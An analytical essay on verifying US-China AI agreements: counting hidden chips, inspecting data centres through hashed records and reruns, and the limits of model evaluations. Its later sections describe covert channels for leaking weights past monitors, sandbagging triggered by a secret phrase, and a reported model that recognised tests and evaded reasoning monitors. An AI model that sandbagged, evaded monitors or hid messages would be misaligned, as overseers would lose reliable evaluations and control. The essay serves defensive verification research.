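### How much could stay hidden under Plan A

The scenario's negotiators want to know where nearly every chip in the world is. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote parts of the scenario, reports that the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. They would move the chips to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors.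 Auditors would also work in chip factories, including those in China, to make sure new chips went to licensed sites too.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, write that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. That figure doesn't show whether a state would declare all its chips. It also comes from discussion of the same plan, so it hardly counts as independent support for the 98.5% figure.

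The scenario expects about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly nine times the total at the end of 2025. If the governments found 98.5%, they would miss 3 million H100e. Yet the hidden Chinese project that the scenario describes has only about 500,000:

500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25%

The supplement on covert projects helps explain the difference. It considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips one year before the deal. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that if the United States carried out its side of the plan well, China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (200,000 to 2.8 million H100e) without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that American agencies would find the project later. So 98.5% looks closer to a pessimistic estimate of how many chips the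 governments would find than to a best guess, and the project in the scenario is only a third of the median size.

All these numbers depend on how well inspections would work, and the inspectors don't exist yet. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the plan's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring is either not started or not on track. The scenario allows about three years for all of it. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. Both may be right, since counting chips in a building the owner has opened to inspectors is much simpler than accounting for every chip on Earth.

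### Would a hidden project fall behind?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Its main argument is that research needs compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would go to AI research, so a hidden project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as much compute as all the declared researchers combined.

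A rough test is to ask how long the hidden project would take to match the effective compute that the declared researchers had at the start of the deal. With a fixed stock of chips, it could only do so by improving its methods:

years needed = log(compute disadvantage) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

| Hidden compute (H100e) | Disadvantage | Years if methods improve 10× a year | Years at 3× a year | Years at 1.5× a year |
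|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200× | 2.3 | 4.8 | 13 |
| 1.5 million | 67× | 1.8 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 3 million | 33× | 1.5 | 3.2 | 9 |

The first two rates are estimates for the AI industry as a whole, which has far more chips to experiment with than a hidden project would. The smallest project would need ten years only if its methods improved by less than about 1.7 times a year. That is plausible if the project works alone with 1/200 of the world's research compute, but much less plausible if it can copy what everyone else discovers.

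The test also favours the declared side, because it treats all declared researchers as one team. If the leading company had a fifth of their compute, it would have 40 times as much as the smallest hidden project. At threefold improvement a year, the project would close that gap in 3.4 years instead of 4.8. But declared developers would keep working, and under Plan A they would also keep adding chips. A hidden project with a small, fixed stock of chips would never overtake them if it used the same methods as everyone else.

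The stock would also shrink as chips failed. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post understood that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, a project that began with 500,000 H100e would have about 164,000 after five years and 54,000 after ten. A careful government would set aside spares, but those chips would not be doing research in the meantime. Starting to track chips early therefore limits the initial stock and also prevents its owner from replacing chips that fail.

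So the conclusion that the project would fall behind seems sound, but the project could still be harmful. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100e could perform 1.7 × 10^27 operations, about 1,700 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If some level of capability is dangerous regardless of what others have, the project's lag behind the leaders would offer little protection.

Finding hidden chips matters even more when the leading developers have paused. In the discussion of the launch post, a member of the AI Futures Project acknowledged that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give one under a long pause. By 2040, a secret project with those chips might have improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while the rest of the world had made no progress. A strict treaty like the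 one Scher and colleagues propose therefore needs a much better search than Plan A does.

A reader who favoured the pause guessed that spies would have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a hidden project. By the arithmetic used for Iraq, a search with a 70% chance of success that found nothing would lower an 80% suspicion only to 55%. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, better technology, including lie detectors, has convinced both governments by 2040 that no covert project exists. Such lie detectors would have to work on trained intelligence officers, and Baker and colleagues point out that governments could also abuse them.

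### Chips missing from the first count

Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's first declarations of compute. This is a serious problem for smuggled chips, but less so for chips that crossed a border legally, since a false declaration would have to match the seller's records in another country. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is larger than the scenario's hidden project. Those chips have many owners, who might not want to hand them over to a secret state laboratory, and the chips would be at least three years old by 2029. Even so, a government that could collect most of them would have much of the stock it needed before any diversion began.

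The supplement's estimate also assumes that China prepares for only a year. A government that expected a treaty, or wanted a reserve, might start sooner. Negotiations would give it warning of a treaty, and talks between rival powers can take years. If states set up registers only after agreeing on everything else, the unregistered stock will have grown in the meantime.

Chips that China makes for itself are harder to count from abroad because no foreign seller has a record of them. Outsiders have to infer their number and sometimes revise it. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site by 9%, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e. Epoch had reduced its count of one chip type from 118,000 to about 105,000 and added nearly 8,000 of another. If Huawei kept making 880,000 H100e a year, as Somala estimates for 2026, a project of 500,000 would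 need only 19% of three years' output, and outside estimates of production can easily be wrong by that much.

Plan A would put inspectors in the Chinese factories, a large concession for a government that treats chipmaking as a matter of national security. The United States would have to make the same concession, and Chinese inspectors would have the harder job. Somala estimates that Nvidia's chips for 2026 amount to about 23 million H100e, so a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would be just over 2% of one year's output. China could be confident that no such American stock existed only if Nvidia's records were accurate to within about 2% and China believed them.

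### Leaked methods and ordinary computers

Tracking chips does not stop a hidden project from using other people's ideas. Plan A would help such a project, because declared developers would have to publish their research. The scenario accepts that a new approach to AI would go straight to any covert project. Plan A therefore aims for declared progress to come mainly from more chips, which a hidden project can't copy, while regulators slow the search for better methods. It also distinguishes ideas that spread easily, such as a new model design, from things that are harder to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises.

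Publication might discourage companies from looking for better methods, because rivals could use whatever they found. But according to a commenter on the launch post, Romeo Dean, a co-author, has agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another commenter doubted that governments could slow such research by more than a factor of two, because regulators would struggle to recognise an important discovery in a dull technical paper. He had much more confidence in their ability to control chips, because chips are physical objects.

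Other readers wanted to restrict publication instead, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. But both governments would then learn of any major discovery, and they are the parties best able to run a hidden project. Secrecy might keep a dangerous method from small groups, but it would not reassure the American government about China.

Phones and laptops are a smaller concern for now. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A government could hardly link that many in secret. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. If the production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, Plan A would limit production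 or require designs that can't train AI.

Better training methods and hardware would eventually undermine the search by reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. If a university department's computers were enough, a register that covered 98.5% of the world's AI chips would still leave out far more than such a project needed. Both Plan A and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues therefore depend on starting while frontier models still need thousands of specialised chips.

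## How a closed model or data centre could be checked without exposing it

Finding a country's chips doesn't reveal what they are used for or how good the resulting models are. To learn that, a verifier has to look inside the data centres. The country may have good reason to refuse, even if it is following every rule, because an inspector who could read everything on an AI developer's servers could also steal the developer's best model.

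### Why honest states refuse inspections

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to stop, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect everything, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

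Their model shows how good the monitoring has to be. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state will keep an agreement if:

[s + d(1 − s)] × V ≥ s × G − c

Here *s* is the chance that a secret attempt to build a weapon succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *V* is the value of the agreement, which the state loses if its cheating comes out. *G* is what it would gain from the weapon, and *c* is the cost of the attempt. The model assumes that everyone learns of a finished weapon immediately.

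Suppose *s* is 10%, *V* is 20, *G* is 100 and *c* is 2. The monitors then have to detect at least a third of unfinished attempts, or 89% if the weapon is worth 200 instead. A state that expected advanced AI to decide a war would therefore need very good monitoring before it agreed to limits.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies could see them under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection, partly because it would have revealed how low its military stocks were. In the early 1980s the United States proposed almost unrestricted inspections of Soviet and American missile facilities, then concluded that it could not safely accept them. For the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, its negotiators proposed the safer method of giving access to a single factory, where a sensor would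 show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

Coe and Vaynman also apply the argument to Iraq. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup, so Saddam Hussein had reason to keep inspectors away from his palaces and bodyguards. The argument explains Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s better than it explains why inspections failed to prevent war in 2003, when Iraq admitted inspectors even to presidential sites.

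The trade-off is in one respect worse for AI than for missiles, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. A training method is even easier to steal, because an inspector might remember it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all the chips are.

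In another respect, AI may be easier to inspect safely than missiles. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that people remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine a computer program in advance to make sure it releases only the agreed result. Such a program could check a data centre without exposing its secrets, as the sensor did at the missile factory.

### Recording the work without reading it

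The most detailed plan for such a system is a working draft by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It covers declared compute and would work roughly as follows:

1. A splitter in the fibre-optic cable copies everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, including users' questions and the model's answers. The prover keeps the copy, or a way to reproduce it.
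2. A simple device converts each stretch of data into a hash, a short digital fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can recompute its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the data behind them. It can't substitute a harmless version, because the hash would not match.
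4. The data goes into a sealed room inside the prover's own building. Computers there run the model that the prover says it used on the recorded inputs, and check that they get the recorded outputs. They also check whether the work broke any rules.
5. Only the verdict leaves the room.

Suppose a company claims that a cluster only answers customers' questions with an approved model. If the company secretly used a different model, the rerun would produce different answers. If it secretly trained a new one, it would eventually have to send the results out through the cable, and it would need to account for that data with an innocent computation that reproduced it exactly.

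Each side would put its own computer in the sealed room, and a third party would add another, so the two sides would not have to trust the same machine. No verdict would leave the room until all the machines had received the same data and agreed. Cankaya prefers this to designing a chip that both sides trust, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that even an electron microscope can hardly detect. Both sides would need to trust only simple parts, such as the glass splitters, which they could examine themselves. The prover would also receive a copy of everything the verifier's recording device sent out, to confirm that the device was sending only hashes.

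Harack and colleagues would put the checking computers in a neutral data centre that the two sides build and guard together. That would require fewer secure rooms, but the prover would have to send its most sensitive data outside its own buildings.

Exact reruns are difficult because chips round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. The same model can therefore give slightly different outputs from one run to the next. The prover would have to log details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip was handling at once. Cankaya has used such details to reproduce the rounding exactly for a small model, Qwen3 4B.

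### How many checks are enough

The verifier doesn't have to rerun everything. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record follows the same formula as a model's chance of solving a problem in repeated attempts:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the work is false, the chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier catches the prover about 95% of the time.

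| Random checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The total number of records does not matter, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. But on a million H100s, 1% of the work over 100 days is 24 million chip-hours, more than eight times what DeepSeek reported for training V3. A hidden run of V3's size would be about 0.12% of that fleet's work, and the verifier would need about 2,600 checks for a 95% chance of catching it.

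The formula assumes the record is complete. Work on undeclared chips would never be sampled, so inspectors would have to search for those chips separately. The prover must also be unable to predict which records the verifier will pick. The records must represent similar amounts of work, because otherwise a dishonest prover could hide a whole training run in a single record among billions.

Another assumption is that the check never fails. If a rerun detects a false record only half the time, 300 checks catch the cheat 78% of the time instead of 95%. False alarms are just as serious. If 1% of honest records failed to match because of software faults, 300 checks would wrongly flag an honest prover 95% of the time. A cheat could also blame a real mismatch on a malfunction. Cankaya cites Iraq as a warning against escalating a dispute over ambiguous evidence, and wants both sides to agree in advance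 on how to investigate a mismatch.

Random checks favour the verifier when a state wants to hide its cheating, because a state that tampers with its records every day has to escape every check to avoid being caught.

### Secrets that could still leak

A prover might try to smuggle the results of hidden work out of its own cluster, past the recording devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to prevent this. The gateway would overwrite the parts of each message where someone could hide data, and send messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing could not carry hidden data. When it needed a random number, it would combine one from each side so that neither side could choose the result.

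The largest leak they could not close is in the model's answers. If reruns match only approximately, the prover can choose between nearly identical answers to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to:

0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second

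At that speed, a one-terabyte model could be copied out of the building in under three days. Exact reruns would mostly solve this problem, and DeepSeek has published software that makes a model's output reproducible. The prover could also send messages by faking hardware failures, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

The prover, in turn, must guard against the verifier's equipment sending the prover's secrets out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that engineers could keep these hidden signals below a few thousand bits per second around a data centre, but could hardly eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a one-page description of a training method would take less than half a minute. The sealed room therefore needs much stricter protection than the rest of the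 building. Cankaya considers this practical because the room might hold only three racks of servers.

### What engineers have built so far

In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expected verification to remain hard even then for weapons that carry their own AI.

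Harack and colleagues describe two ways to check data centres. One uses confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips that lets parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The feature already exists, so states could start using it soon. But its designers did not intend it to withstand attack by a great power, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to assume that the United States or China could not break it. The other way is to add new recording hardware to the network, as Cankaya proposes. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce this hardware in as little as several months, while new security features inside AI chips would take years to spread. Both approaches also need a neutral data centre, which does not seem to exist yet.

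| Part of the system | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Recording network traffic | In commercial use, for example at the Frankfurt stock exchange |
| Confidential computing | On sale in recent AI chips |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | Prototype by researchers at Rice University |
| The complete gateway | Design and a slow software simulation |
| Exact reruns | Demonstrated on a small model |
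| Recording and rerunning work on a full rack | Pilot under construction |
| Sealed room with rival computers | Design |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal |

A simulation of the gateway handled about 39 million bits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a typical data centre link. Cankaya and colleagues expect dedicated hardware to be fast enough, and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as paying a small team of engineers for a few months. They say specialists should then try to break it.

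Two companies have begun verification work on real servers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which will record and rerun work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing has opened racks of H100 servers to a government-funded team that attacks the verification methods and publishes its findings, including failures. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither company has yet shown that a system can withstand a determined state.

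Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. Such a proof shows mathematically that someone performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data involved. Producing these proofs is still slow. Cankaya cites a test in which proving one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one chip. At that speed, 300 such proofs would take almost three days, and frontier models are far larger. Most of these methods also require the prover to publish the model's basic structure.

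### Testing a model that nobody may see

Even a perfect record of the computing work would not show how capable a model is. Outside evaluators can normally only ask a model questions and read its answers. They would learn more from its weights and training data, but developers are reluctant to share them.

Harack describes a demonstration in which neither side had to reveal its secrets. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. An evaluator could use the same approach to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. The questions need to stay private because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and because a developer who knew them could train the model to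 pass.

The evaluator would need to know that it was testing the right model. The developer could give the verifier a hash of the weights, and rerunning a random sample of the data centre's work could then confirm that it was using those weights.

Harack and colleagues note that showing a model can do something is much easier than showing it can't. Suppose a model finds a serious software flaw in one attempt out of 100. By the same formula as for random checks, an evaluator who allows 20 attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed. A government that can run 1,000 attempts and check the results automatically will almost certainly find the flaw. Better instructions or tools may raise the success rate further, and the model's owner may have had months to work out which ones help. A test score therefore gives a lower bound on the model's ability, but not an upper bound.

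An owner who wants a model to look weak could train it to give poor answers unless the question contains a secret phrase, which an evaluator would have almost no chance of guessing. Harack and colleagues list such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the open-ended problems of testing models. An evaluator with access to the weights could train the model further on the task, which might restore the hidden ability. But this is the access owners least want to give, so there is again a trade-off between transparency and security.

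A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if its owner did not intend this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. When such a model behaves well or performs badly in a test, the evaluator can't be sure it would do the same in ordinary use.

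Records of ordinary work could help, because the prover commits to them before anyone knows which ones the verifier will examine. Cankaya notes that evaluators could also return to old records with better software, so a cheat would have to guess what future tools might detect. But the records show only what people asked the model to do, so if nobody asked it to design a weapon, they provide little evidence of whether it could.

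Counting compute can supply part of the missing upper bound. If a verifier knows how many chips a country has and establishes that at least 99% of their work was answering customers' questions, then at most 1% went into secret training. This limits the compute a hidden model could have used, but not how good the developer's methods were.

### Would rivals agree to any of this?

In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November. The Chinese government's version uses "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to superintelligence in the usual sense.

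Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The announcements commit the two governments to exchanging views and reporting incidents, but do not mention inspections. Incident reports could prevent a misunderstanding, for example if one government explained that an AI system had escaped its developer's control before attacking computers in the other country. But the other government would have no new way to check that explanation.

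The leaders' public positions also differed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails when the first session of the dialogue took place. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contained that commitment.

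The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare for verification. In its 2026 report, IFP recommends that the two countries develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and that the US government and industry set up shared test sites and build a fully verifiable data centre. The report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP is not convinced that a slowdown will be necessary, but thinks it is worth preparing for one. It also wants tighter export controls to extend the American lead, which may make China less willing to cooperate.

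Sceptics of arms control doubt that better technology would solve the main problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington is so attached to its agreements that it hesitates to call out violations or act on them. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a state would be deterred from cheating if monitors detected a third of its unfinished attempts and always responded. If they detected 95% but responded to only 40% of the violations that came to light, the state would gain by cheating. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, warns against the wishful belief that limits on weapons will solve the problem of deterring both Russia and China.

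The sceptics have some historical support. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that, on a pessimistic reading, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology without having a substitute for it. States gave up biological weapons partly because they had nuclear ones, and it isn't clear what would substitute for advanced AI.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* replies that rivals have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that political upheaval inside a country can make an agreement possible. At such moments, states that expected to be deceived have sometimes accepted agreements, but with intensive verification.

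Verification would address some of the sceptics' objections better than others. In 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Cankaya's system could help to show whether China had paused development at declared data centres, but it could not ensure that the United States would respond if China had not.
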